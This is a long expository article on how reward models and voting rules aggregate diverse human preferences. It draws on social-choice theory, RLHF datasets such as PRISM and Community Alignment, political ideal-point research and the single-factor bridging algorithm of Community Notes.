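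Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and co-authors, which gives less weight to responses in crowded regions. Each response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other sampled response. The four versions of b would then together have roughly the weight that b had alone. If users' preferences vary smoothly across the space, adding a near-copy hardly changes any score. However, the developer must choose how to measure distance between responses, and that choice also determines how much c counts. The remedy corrects for duplicates, but it doesn't establish whether c deserves more than a fifth of the weight.

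### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that influences a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, most obviously who the person is. In their example, an assistant that helps students apply to college can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather read about something else. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and lose one point each when the assistant mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points each. Mentioning the grant raises the average by 3.2 points, but it wins only 20% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it lower.

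Hidden context does not always cause this problem. The researchers prove that the scores rank responses by their average value to users if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, independently of the others. Ordinary carelessness might come close to meeting this condition. The Pell Grant example does not meet it, because almost all the disagreement concerns one kind of response and varies with users' incomes.

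Comparisons can also leave out the information needed to find the best response on average. In the five-user example, suppose each user's liking for an answer is a number from 0 to 1. For the two users who rank b first, the numbers are 1 for b, 0.5 for c and 0 for a. For the other three, they are 1 for a and 0 for c, but the number for b could be almost anything in between.

| How much the three users like b | Average for a | Average for b | Average for c |
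|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Both rows produce the same rankings. If users always choose the answer they like more, both rows also produce the same training data and the same scores, although users like b most on average in the first row and a in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average liking from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also prove that a reward model can get this order wrong even when the majority agrees with the average on every pair, as in the second row.

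Researchers tested the idea on a dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. A reward model trained on all the data was not given the instruction each annotator followed. On pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers, this model scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. The figure was 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness data and 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness data.

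The combined model was still a reasonable compromise. It identified the more helpful response to ordinary prompts 68.2% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the harmlessness model, which is about the same as guessing. The jailbreak figures measure how reward models judge pairs of responses. The researchers did not train chatbots on the scores to see how they would behave. The experiment also used two instructions that were bound to conflict on jailbreak prompts, so it provides little evidence of how large the effect is when annotators follow the same instructions and differ only in taste.

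### When everyone agrees and the model does not

The Borda count respects unanimity, meaning that if every user prefers b to c, b gets more points. But the result that training follows Borda scores assumes that the model can give each response any score, independently of the others. Real reward models have to score responses that weren't in their training data, so they compute every score from one set of trained parameters.

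*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple reward model that scores a response as a weighted sum of fixed features. This resembles reward models that take their features from a pretrained language model and learn only the weights. The researchers check two axioms, or basic requirements for a fair rule. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the first gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires the scores to match the majority's preference on every pair of responses whenever the model can represent a ranking that does so. The researchers prove that training with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad family of similar losses, violates both axioms for some populations.

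A reward model can contradict a preference that every user shares. Suppose four responses have two features each, with the values (2, 1) for a, (1, 1) for b, (0, 0) for c and (−0.02, 0.01) for d. Three users weight the features by 1 and 3, so they rank the responses a, b, d, c. Two users weight them by −1 and 0.5, so they rank them d, c, b, a. All five prefer d to c. If the developer samples every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives weights of about 0.17 and 0.16, so c scores 0 and d scores about −0.002, which ranks c above d. This happens because the same two weights have to fit all six pairs, and c and d are so similar that misordering them adds almost nothing to the loss.

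An error of 0.002 would hardly matter in practice, and the theorem does not establish how often larger errors occur. But it shows that a voting rule's guarantees may not hold when a model has to generalise. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the unanimity failure to richer models. Counting only which response the majority prefers in each comparison does not solve the problem either. Ge and colleagues prove that every weighted-sum rule based on majorities alone must sometimes overrule a unanimous preference, though they also construct a more elaborate rule that satisfies both axioms.

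### How much the average user can lose

Axioms show that something can go wrong, but not how much users lose. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss as distortion, the highest average utility that any chatbot could achieve divided by the average utility of the chatbot that training produces. A distortion of 2 means that users get half the average utility they could have had. The paper's bounds on distortion are for the worst possible population.

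The analysis assumes that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses between responses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to that user's own utilities. A number β, the same for all users, sets how closely choices follow utilities. With β = 5, a user picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 more than 99% of the time, but picks one worth 0.6 over one worth 0.5 only 62% of the time. The developer has unlimited comparisons and, in the basic version, draws the two responses in each pair independently.

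If each user contributes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(β) = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

A standard reward model can do worse. If nothing limits how far the chatbot may move from its original behaviour, the reward model's worst-case distortion is above D(β) and at most D(β)². For large β, it is at least about twice D(β).

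| β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for a standard reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

The unavoidable part comes from small groups who care intensely. Suppose β = 5 and 2.5% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining users value it at 0 and all others at 0.01. Users then split about evenly between any two responses, and a slight adjustment to the numbers makes the split exact. The special response is worth about 2.5 times as much to the average user as any other, but a method that uses one comparison per user cannot identify it. A user in the small group cares 100 times as much as the others, but their choice probabilities differ from 50% by only about 39 times as much, because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens at high probabilities.

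Equal scores for all responses would fit these votes perfectly. Scores can therefore fit pooled votes well even when users disagree, so the close fit on Chatbot Arena does not prove that its users agree. Gölz and colleagues point out that their bounds also apply to such leaderboards, so the top-ranked model could be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

Developers normally limit how far the chatbot may drift from the original, and this makes the worst case for reward models much worse. Their distortion can grow exponentially with β, while that of Nash learning stays at D(β). The proof uses a response that appears in nearly all comparisons but that the original chatbot hardly ever gives. The reward model ranks the chatbot's usual responses by how well they do against this rare one, and can get their order badly wrong. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the distortion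 can be as large when developers sample the comparisons from the original chatbot. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion may have no upper limit even for a fixed β.

These results show what training cannot rule out, but they don't estimate the typical loss. The case against a single score also depends more on the gap between the two columns than on the size of either, because much of the distortion would remain under any method that uses only one choice from each user.

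### Comparing strength of preference between people

All these averages assume that a utility of 1 means the same for every user. Users' choices cannot confirm this, because doubling a user's utilities and halving that user's β leaves every choice probability unchanged. Someone who always picks the short answer may care a lot about length, or may care only a little and choose carefully (a high β).

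One response is to set a rule for how much each user counts. In *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026) scale each user's preference weights to sum to one, which they say can be viewed as giving all users equal influence. Without some limit, one user with an enormous utility for one response could outweigh everyone else. Equal influence is a reasonable choice about fairness, but it doesn't measure how much each user cares. In the earlier example of hedged medical advice, equal scaling would remove much of the difference in stakes between users.

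Another response is to collect more comparisons from each person. Halpern and colleagues explain that with one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one split evenly between people with strong opposing preferences. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell such populations apart.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, propose recording how long each choice takes. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold in favour of one of them. The evidence drifts towards the preferred option at a speed equal to the difference in utility, so stronger preferences tend to produce faster choices. Without the times, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry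 formula. The researchers prove that including the times lets them recover the population's average preference from unlimited data, even if each anonymous person makes only one choice. In their setting, this reduces the distortion to 1, which means no loss.

In simulations, the error of the ordinary method stopped shrinking as the data grew, while the error of the new method kept falling. The difference was less marked on real data, which consisted of 13,793 decisions by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The researchers fitted each person's choices separately, averaged the results, and compared each method's estimate with that average, using a similarity measure on which 1 is a perfect match. With 5,000 choices, the new method reached about 0.998, while the ordinary method levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. Both scores are very close to a perfect match, and choosing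 between two payments is a much simpler task than judging two long answers.

The method also assumes that everyone has the same threshold, meaning that people are equally cautious even if their preferences differ. It relies heavily on this assumption to make utilities comparable. If some annotators are more careful than others, the method will underestimate the strength of their preferences. Response times would also vary with reading speed and answer length, though the researchers discuss adjusting for reading time. Annotators who knew about the method could exaggerate their preferences by clicking quickly. Standard datasets for training chatbots do not yet include response times, so nobody can say how well the method would work on them.

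### Where one score is good enough

Reward models have worked well, particularly on tasks where evaluators largely agree, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge. The five-user example helps explain why. Suppose a share p of users rank the answers a, b, c and the rest rank them b, c, a, with every pair sampled equally often. Answer a is the median outcome when p is above one half and has the highest Borda score when p is above two thirds, so the two rules select different answers only when p is between those values. If 90% of users hold the first ranking, the reward model and the median both select a, and a personalised model would bring little benefit to most of them.

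Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer another defence in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They point out that developers usually collect at most one label for each pair of responses, so the data record every comparison as a complete win for one response. A reward model trained on such data gives the highest score to a response that beats all the others, if there is one. Developers with several labels for a pair can get the same effect by keeping only the majority's choice. Training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers already reduce their labels to majority votes.

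Majority labels do fix the five-user example. Answer a wins both its comparisons, b wins one and c wins none, so a ranks first however often the developer samples each answer.

The defence is weaker when each pair has only one label, because the winner among the labels may not be the winner among users. If a different randomly chosen user labels each pair in the example, a wins both its contests 36% of the time, b wins both of its own 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the rest of the time. If each pair is instead decided by the majority of three randomly chosen labels, a wins both 42% of the time and b 35%. The result of Xiao and colleagues guarantees consistency with the labels the developer collected, and it takes many labels per pair before those reliably reflect the population.

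Majority labels also omit the size of each majority, so a 51–49 split counts the same as a unanimous vote. They would not help the low-income students in the Pell Grant example, whose preferences would disappear from the data before training began. Xiao and colleagues propose another criterion, group preference matching, to protect subgroups whose preferences differ, and show that standard training does not meet it.

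## How many dimensions users' choices reveal

A developer who replaces one score with several assumes that users differ in ways their past choices can predict. This assumption can be false even when people disagree, because their disagreements may be too irregular to learn from the available data. It can also be true but go unnoticed if users never chose between options on which they differ. One careful test on two datasets of real chatbot users found no benefit from modelling individuals, although both datasets' creators report wide disagreement.

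### Why a good fit proves little

The obvious way to count dimensions is to measure how much of the data each one explains. Political scientists do this with legislators' recorded votes. They place legislators and proposals in a space, predict that each legislator votes for the nearer outcome, and compare the errors with those of a naive rule that predicts everyone votes with the majority. If 40 of 100 legislators vote with the minority, the naive rule makes 40 errors. A model that makes only 10 reduces the errors by 75%.

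Adding a dimension never worsens the best possible fit, and with enough dimensions the fit is perfect. Zeitlin and Coupette (2026) prove this in *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms* for ideal-point models with a family of distance measures. If n users rank m options, the model needs at most n or m − 1 dimensions, whichever is smaller. Any set of rankings of three responses therefore fits exactly in two dimensions, even the three rankings of a majority cycle. When users compare only three or four responses to a prompt, a few dimensions are always enough for a perfect fit, so such a fit is no evidence about their tastes.

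Predicting held-out choices is a better test than fitting the training data, because fitting noise doesn't help a model predict new choices. Eldagla and colleagues compared two models on the same real users. One matched 99.5% of the choices in its training data but only 61% of new ones, while the other matched 72.5% of the training choices and 67% of new ones.

A model with more dimensions may predict users' choices better simply because it captures what everyone likes more accurately. To check whether the extra dimensions capture differences between users, the developer can replace each user's weights with the population's average weights or another user's weights. If accuracy stays the same, the extra dimensions haven't captured anything personal.

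### When many dimensions look like one

Held-out prediction guards against counting too many dimensions, but it can still lead to counting too few. In the US Senate, a single dimension accounts for most recorded votes, and in recent decades a second has added almost nothing. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, tested whether this pattern shows that senators' preferences are one-dimensional. They simulated legislatures of 101 members whose preferences had between 1 and 20 independent dimensions, and varied how far apart the two parties were and on how many dimensions. They then analysed 525 votes from each legislature with W-NOMINATE, a standard method for placing legislators in a space. When the parties were far enough apart on even a few dimensions, the method indicated one or two dimensions for any true number from one to fifteen.

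A calculation shows why. Suppose there are five unrelated issues and two equally large parties, and members' positions on each issue have a standard deviation of one within each party.

| Difference between the parties | Share of all variance on the largest dimension |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Six standard deviations on one issue | 71% |
| Six standard deviations on each of two issues | 83% |

In the last row, the largest dimension combines the two issues that divide the parties, although members' positions on those two issues are unrelated within each party. All five issues still matter equally within the parties. If held-out votes also divided the parties, they would not reveal the hidden issues, because a model that knew only each member's party would predict most of those votes correctly.

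Aldrich and colleagues recommend analysing each party separately. In their simulations, this gave information about the true number of dimensions even when the parties were far apart. In the real Senate, it made the evidence for a single dimension much weaker. Combining votes can also hide dimensions. *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered* finds that voting on individual bills in Congress from 1955 to 2008 was usually complex, but that fewer dimensions appeared when votes were combined into larger groups.

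Genuine ideological consistency would produce the same overall record as party loyalty, so this evidence doesn't prove that senators' preferences have many dimensions. Similarly, a developer who finds that one factor predicts ratings well can use it to predict ratings of similar content from similar users, but can't conclude that users care about only one thing. The developer should fit the model within each camp before discarding the other dimensions. Community Notes is a good candidate for this check because its single factor is meant to capture ideology.

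### When the options are too similar

Users' choices can reveal a preference only if the options differ in that respect. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a person who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some users would like an answer that draws on their faith and others would like a secular one, but if every candidate answer is secular, their choices won't show this difference.

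The researchers examined two dimensions of values from international surveys. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from emphasising economic and physical security to emphasising self-expression. They asked 21 language models for sets of four answers to everyday prompts. On average, only 15% of the sets included an answer that favoured traditional values, and 30% included one that favoured security. Asking a model to write four answers representing diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

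Zhang and colleagues then tested how much this matters for learning, using prompts from PRISM. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe this dataset in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. It contains 8,011 conversations in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 models. Zhang and colleagues replaced the human choices with those of GPT-4o, which always picked the answer closer to a given value, such as tradition. They fine-tuned chatbots on these choices, and GPT-4o judged whether the fine-tuned or unmodified chatbots expressed the value better. With PRISM's original answers, the fine-tuned chatbots won only about half the time. With the more varied answers, they won about 70% to 90% of the time.

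The same model supplied the labels and judged the results, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. But the labels in both conditions followed the same rule, so the improvement must have come from the answers. A developer who finds no sign of a preference in data like PRISM should check that the answers users chose between differed in that respect before concluding that users don't care about it.

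### A few weights for each user

Low-rank reward models try to capture individual differences without training a separate model for each person. Bose and colleagues represent each user's reward as a weighted sum of basic scores shared by all users, where the weights cannot be negative and must sum to one. If a response has basic scores of 2 and −1, a user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 values it at 1.1. For a new user, the method keeps the basic scores fixed and estimates only the weights, which should take few comparisons if the population's tastes have few dimensions.

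Shenfeld and colleagues use the same kind of sum but also allow negative weights. They arrange the recorded choices in a table of users and response pairs, and start from the few patterns that best reproduce it, because training from a random start was unstable. They then adjust the basic scores and weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Different sets of basic scores can give identical predictions, so the individual scores have no fixed meaning. For a new user, the system needs answers to only 10 to 20 questions, and it picks those whose answers it is least able to predict.

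In a test with real people, answers personalised in this way beat GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time. That is a good reason to prefer the method to the default, but it alone doesn't show that personal fit was responsible, because the changes might have pleased most users regardless of whom they were tailored to. Showing people answers tailored to someone else would separate the two explanations.

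Shenfeld and colleagues also report large gains over other methods on PRISM. But this experiment probably relied on additional labels, because their method is designed for data in which several users label each pair, and PRISM has one annotator per prompt.

### Removing the individual weights

The method of Eldagla and colleagues, Reward Basis Decomposition, makes it easy to test whether individual weights matter. It splits each user's weights into a part that everyone shares, w, and a personal departure from it, d_i:

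u_i(y) = e(y) · V(w + d_i)

Here e(y) is a list of 4,096 features that an existing reward model computes from the prompt and response, and V converts them into the basic scores. If every d_i is zero, a response gets the same score for every user.

The researchers applied the method to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected from 3,603 annotators in five countries. From Community Alignment they took 200 users who each had at least 50 usable comparisons in English (median 225). From PRISM they used 1,029 users, with a median of only 15 held-out comparisons per user. On Community Alignment they tried ranks of 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20, with five runs at each rank, and held out whole conversation turns for testing.

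The existing reward model predicted 64% of held-out choices on Community Alignment, and the new method predicted about 67%. The whole improvement came from the part of the new method shared across users. Removing the personal terms changed accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. On PRISM too, a user's own weights predicted their choices no better than another user's weights did.

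The researchers checked several explanations for this result. Personalisation gave no gain when they removed the penalty that keeps personal terms small, or when they looked separately at the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons. They also fitted the shared part on 140 users and estimated personal terms for the other 60. Personalisation lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 65.4% after five comparisons and gave no improvement after fifty.

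To check whether the method could detect personal tastes at all, the researchers tested it on users whose tastes they had set. On 60 artificial users, a user's own weights predicted their choices better than another user's weights did, by 40 percentage points. The researchers also planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM users by altering the features of real responses. The users' own weights then predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for a single shared set.

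The PRISM check shows that about 15 comparisons per user can be enough to find a very strong preference, but the method could easily miss subtler ones. The planted preference shifted the features in a single direction by half the typical distance between two responses. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two responses typically differ along a randomly chosen direction by only 1/64 of that distance, so the planted difference was about 32 times the natural one.

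Forbidding negative weights reduced a one-dimensional model to guessing on the artificial users, but barely hurt one on Community Alignment. There, the model of Bose and colleagues came within half a percentage point of the existing reward model, and when Eldagla and colleagues allowed negative weights, only 13 of 1,000 fitted users ended up with reversed preferences. Developers should allow negative weights when testing for opposed tastes, but the result on artificial users is no reason to expect such tastes in real users.

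For a developer with a similar reward model and a few hundred comparisons per user, these results justify keeping one shared score until personal weights predict held-out choices better than it does, though they don't support telling users that everyone wants the same thing.

### A formatting error that predicted choices

Eldagla and colleagues found that the model of Bose and colleagues was much less accurate than the original paper had reported. They attribute the difference to a bug in the released code, and say that private correspondence with the original researchers supports this explanation. The code stored each chosen response as ordinary text but each rejected response as a list, so the rejected ones reached the model with extra brackets and quotation marks. The model could identify the preferred response by its lack of brackets. With the bug fixed, held-out accuracy fell from about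 98% to about 59%.

Testing on held-out data did not expose the error because those responses had the same brackets. Swapping users' weights would have raised suspicion, since a model that relies on brackets works equally well with anyone's weights. Bose and colleagues also used held-out accuracy to decide how many basic scores to allow, so that choice is unreliable too wherever the bug affected their data. The bug removes much of the evidence that this low-rank model works on real users, though it does not show that low-rank models are a bad idea.

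### Do users mostly agree?

The best model on Community Alignment got about a third of held-out choices wrong. Some of those errors must come from people choosing carelessly or inconsistently, but others could reflect tastes that the model couldn't represent, so we can't conclude that chatbot users have nearly the same tastes.

The model used features from a reward model that scores a response the same way for every user, and training the reward model to do so may have discarded details that matter only to some people. The model also applied the same weights to all of a user's prompts. Someone might always want short answers to coding questions and long answers to medical ones. If they ask equal numbers of each, the best single weight for length is close to zero, and the model would treat them as indifferent to length even though their preferences are consistent.

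*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) learns several reward functions and uses the prompt to determine how much each one counts. It also proves that if a population contains groups with different preferences, a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that no amount of data can remove. Suppose half of users choose answer A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. A single score predicts 50%, for an average training loss of 0.69 per choice, while a model given each user's group could reach 0.33. The theorem applies only if such groups exist, and it does not establish that they do.

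The choice of users also matters. Restricting the test to English removed much of Community Alignment's international variety, because two thirds of its comparisons are in other languages. Similarity between the answers that users compared could also explain the result on PRISM. It is a weaker explanation for Community Alignment, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately varied the answers that annotators saw at the start of each conversation.

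### What the datasets' creators found

Zhang and colleagues base their claim of wide disagreement on a separate survey of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries. Participants chose among a chatbot's default answer, a balanced answer and answers the researchers had selected to represent opposite values. The researchers scored each choice of one of these selected answers as 0, 0.5 or 1, then averaged each person's scores. Most people were near the middle, but in every country a substantial share leaned clearly towards each combination of values.

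Some of that spread must be chance. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts, and 70% of the prompts concerned the two dimensions, so each person saw about seven prompts per dimension if those prompts were evenly divided. If everyone picked at random among the three selected answers, a quarter of people would still average more than 0.2 away from the middle. A better measure of stable disagreement would be how well a person's score on half of the prompts predicts their score on the other half. Still, the survey is a good reason to include answers that reflect different values when collecting preferences.

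Kirk and colleagues report that no model won a majority among PRISM's US participants. When the most popular model appeared alongside three others, people rated it highest at most 45% of the time. The researchers conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. That is probably true, but the 45% figure is weak evidence for it. Even if users differed only by chance, as the Luce model assumes, an AI model with a one-point lead over three equal rivals would be chosen about 48% of the time.

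Their comparisons between groups are more informative. Differences between people persisted when they asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists. Model rankings also changed with the participants' region, although samples of 100 people were noisy. Non-white participants tended to be worse off when the researchers chose a model using ratings from 100 white Americans than when they used ratings from a representative group of 100. A developer who uses one score for everyone therefore still needs to consider whose ratings determine it.

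In PRISM's opening survey, most participants thought it important that a chatbot be factual, fluent and helpful, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether it should reflect their values, which had an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. If general quality decides most choices, a single score can predict them fairly well while missing disagreements on the prompts where values matter. However, these stated preferences correlated only weakly with what participants said about the answers they chose.

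If a single score leaves something out, a few more dimensions may not capture it. Zeitlin and Coupette cite a growing body of research in which ideal-point models with one to three dimensions and straight-line distance fit preferences poorly, even in politics. The poor fit is a reason to reject those models, but it doesn't show that tastes have many dimensions, because people may not judge options by straight-line distance.

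Community Alignment includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged. Researchers could use these to measure disagreement without first choosing a reward model. They could then test whether people who disagree with the majority on some prompts do so in a consistent direction on others.

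## Preferences that a single axis leaves out

A one-factor model can predict most ratings well and still leave out everything that some users care about. It can also place those users in the middle of the axis, where they look like moderates. X's Community Notes uses a single factor and publishes its ratings, so researchers can measure how much disagreement that factor doesn't capture.

### Ten users in the middle

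Suppose 100 people in a town use a local news feed. Forty-five want a new bypass, 45 oppose it, and none of these 90 cares about any other issue. The other ten use wheelchairs, want step-free access to public buildings and have no view on the bypass. The feed carries ten posts about each issue, five for and five against. A user's reaction to a post is 1 if they agree, −1 if they disagree and 0 if the issue doesn't interest them.

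The squared reactions to the bypass posts add up to 900 (90 users times ten posts), and those to the access posts add up to 100. A one-factor model has to predict every reaction as the user's weight times the post's value. The best fit gives the bypass's supporters a weight of 1, its opponents −1 and the ten wheelchair users 0. It reproduces the bypass reactions perfectly and predicts 0 for every access post, so it keeps 90% of the squared variation. Giving the wheelchair users any weight would make the fit worse, because if they had a share s of the total squared weight, the model would keep at most 900(1 − s) + 100s, which is highest when s is zero.

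The model correctly predicts that the ten will ignore posts about the bypass. But it also predicts that nobody will react to posts about step-free access, and it would predict the same if all ten opposed it.

The developer would make a further error by reading the weights as positions on an axis. That would put the ten users halfway between the two camps, in the same place as someone who wanted a smaller road. With 45 users on either side, the median falls on these ten, so the developer would expect a smaller road to beat both the full bypass and no road by 55 votes to 45. In fact, the ten have no view on the road and would abstain, leaving both votes tied at 45 each.

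### Are people who look moderate really moderate?

Political scientists face the same problem when they reduce a person's survey answers to one liberal–conservative score. Someone who mixes liberal and conservative answers gets a score near the centre, whatever the reason. *Moderates* (Fowler, Hill and colleagues, 2023) tries to separate people with centrist views from those who answer carelessly and those whose sincere views don't fit one dimension.

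Fowler (2022) drew mainly on surveys of more than 280,000 Americans. A statistical model assigned each respondent a probability of belonging to each of three types. For the one-dimensional type, the chance of a given answer rises or falls steadily with the person's position on the liberal–conservative scale. People of the idiosyncratic type all have the same chance of giving a particular answer to a question, but that chance can differ between questions. Inattentive people have a 50% chance of giving either answer to any question. The paper reports that nearly three quarters of Americans fit the single dimension, and that most of these are moderate.

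Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a critique also called *Moderates*, object that the model makes the idiosyncratic type too narrow. It lets one-dimensional people fall anywhere along a line but requires all idiosyncratic people to resemble a single profile. If that profile is liberal on social issues and conservative on economic ones, people with the reverse combination don't match it. The model will usually put them near the middle of the line instead, because their liberal and conservative answers balance out.

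Broockman and Lauderdale simulated 5,000 people whose views in 15 policy areas were unrelated to each other, along with 10,000 others whose views depended partly or wholly on ideology. The model classified three quarters of the 5,000 as fitting the single dimension, and it labelled them moderates about twice as often as the others.

Fowler and colleagues have more direct evidence that some centrists are real. One survey had separate questions on abolishing the minimum wage and raising it to $15 an hour. People the model classed as moderates were much more likely than others to reject both proposals. Two questions about one issue can reveal a middle position that a single yes-or-no question would miss, and Broockman and Lauderdale recommend collecting more data of this kind. However, they also cite an earlier study by Broockman in which, on the typical issue, only 18% of voters supported a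 policy more moderate than those of both parties.

When Fowler and colleagues added a second dimension to their model, the idiosyncratic group shrank. They take this as a sign that public opinion has more structure than one dimension captures. Their critics reply that a model with two dimensions will fit more people than a model with one, whatever those people's politics.

The simulations show that the figure of three quarters is unreliable, but not how many real voters are centrists. A developer who finds users in the middle of an axis therefore needs to ask them about the middle option. If the news feed's developer asked the ten wheelchair users about a smaller bypass, they would say they don't care about that either.

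### How Community Notes separates helpfulness from viewpoint

Community Notes must decide which notes to show under misleading posts. Until February 2022, it used a majority rule that required at least 84% of a note's raters to find it helpful, according to Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*. A single camp could meet that requirement if it supplied enough of the ratings. X replaced the rule with a form of bridging, which favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other.

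A rater can call a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm predicts the rating that rater u will give note n with the formula

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

This is the earlier formula with a common quality term, plus two constants: μ, a baseline for all ratings, and i_u, the rater's general generosity. The factors f_u and f_n describe viewpoint. The quality term i_n, called the note intercept, measures how helpful raters find the note after the model adjusts for their viewpoints. The basic rule publishes a note if its intercept is at least 0.40.

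To see the effect, suppose the baseline is 0.4, all raters are equally generous, and their factors are either 1 or −1.

| Note | Ratings from the two camps | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly liked | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One-sided | 1.0 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If 90% of the raters belong to the camp that likes the one-sided note, its average rating is 0.92, which is higher than the other note's 0.9. The formula attributes much of that support to viewpoint, so only the broadly liked note passes the threshold. (In practice the fitting procedure also pulls every term towards zero, especially for notes and raters with few ratings.)

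The formula works with any number of factors. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports that X uses only one to avoid overfitting, but expects to add more as the data grow.

### What the single factor measures

The algorithm learns its factor from ratings alone, with no information about anyone's politics. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examined 135 million ratings and compared the factor with independent estimates of users' politics in 13 countries, based on which members of parliament each account followed.

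In the United States, about 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had factors on one side of zero, and about 95% of notes on posts by Democrats had factors on the other. The factor also followed the main political divide in the other countries. If two notes were on opposite sides of zero, the posters' political positions correctly indicated which was which about 81% of the time on average across the 13 countries, ranging from 73% in Israel to 85% in Poland. In Japan and Brazil, the factor reflected attitudes towards elites and institutions as well as left and right. One number can therefore combine several disagreements, in proportions that vary between countries.

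Bridging publishes few notes on the subjects that divide people most. Around the 2024 US presidential election, X published 6.9% of election-related notes, compared with 14.7% of all notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found smaller gaps for elections in Britain, France and Germany. X published 39% of notes about scams and impersonation. An accurate note can fail because one camp rejects it, but the gap doesn't show how often this happens, since election notes may also be worse on average. Adding a second factor would not solve this problem, because the problem comes from requiring agreement between camps.

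### Evidence for a second axis

Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one factor is enough by fitting the same formula with different numbers of factors. Their main dataset had 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters. They held out 2% of the ratings and measured the root mean squared error of the predictions for them, on a scale from 0 to 1. X withdrew the data before they finished testing three factors, so they repeated the comparison on a later, smaller release.

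| Number of factors | Error, 212.9 million ratings | Error, 55.7 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3759 | 0.3771 |
| 1 | 0.2936 | 0.3085 |
| 2 | 0.2784 | 0.2899 |
| 3 | Not completed | 0.2892 |

The second factor reduces the error about a fifth as much as the first does in the larger dataset, and about a quarter as much in the smaller one. The third factor barely reduces the error further.

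The researchers also shuffled the ratings among the existing pairs of raters and notes. Two factors fitted to the shuffled ratings split the variation evenly, so a large share for the second factor is not evidence that the factor is real. Unlike the factors fitted to the real ratings, these did not improve predictions of held-out ratings at all.

A second factor could still reflect only certain subjects, rather than a viewpoint that raters carry from one subject to another. To test this, Andreou and Sirivianos removed all the notes they had classed as about COVID or Ukraine and estimated each rater's position from eight other topics. They fixed those positions, used half the COVID and Ukraine ratings to place the notes, and predicted the other half. For COVID, the error fell from 0.3835 with no factors to 0.3348 with one and 0.2705 with two. For Ukraine, it fell from 0.3831 to 0.3517 and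 then 0.2822. The second factor reduced the error more than the first on both topics, even though the raters' positions came entirely from other subjects.

Shuffling the second-axis positions among raters removed the gain. Eldagla and colleagues ran a similar test on chatbot users and found that swapping personal weights made no difference. The results may differ because most Community Notes ratings concern politics and raters choose which notes to judge, while many chatbot prompts give people little to disagree about.

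The existence of a second axis is much better established than what it measures. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret it as trust in institutions, because notes on COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on it. Notes on immigration, which divide raters most strongly on the political axis, lie near the centre of the second axis. The finding about attitudes towards elites in Japan and Brazil fits this interpretation, but nobody asked the raters how far they trust institutions. The transfer test does not confirm the interpretation either, because the second factor in that test matched the main model's two axes equally weakly. Part of the axis may also reflect region or language.

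### Dull notes and divisive notes

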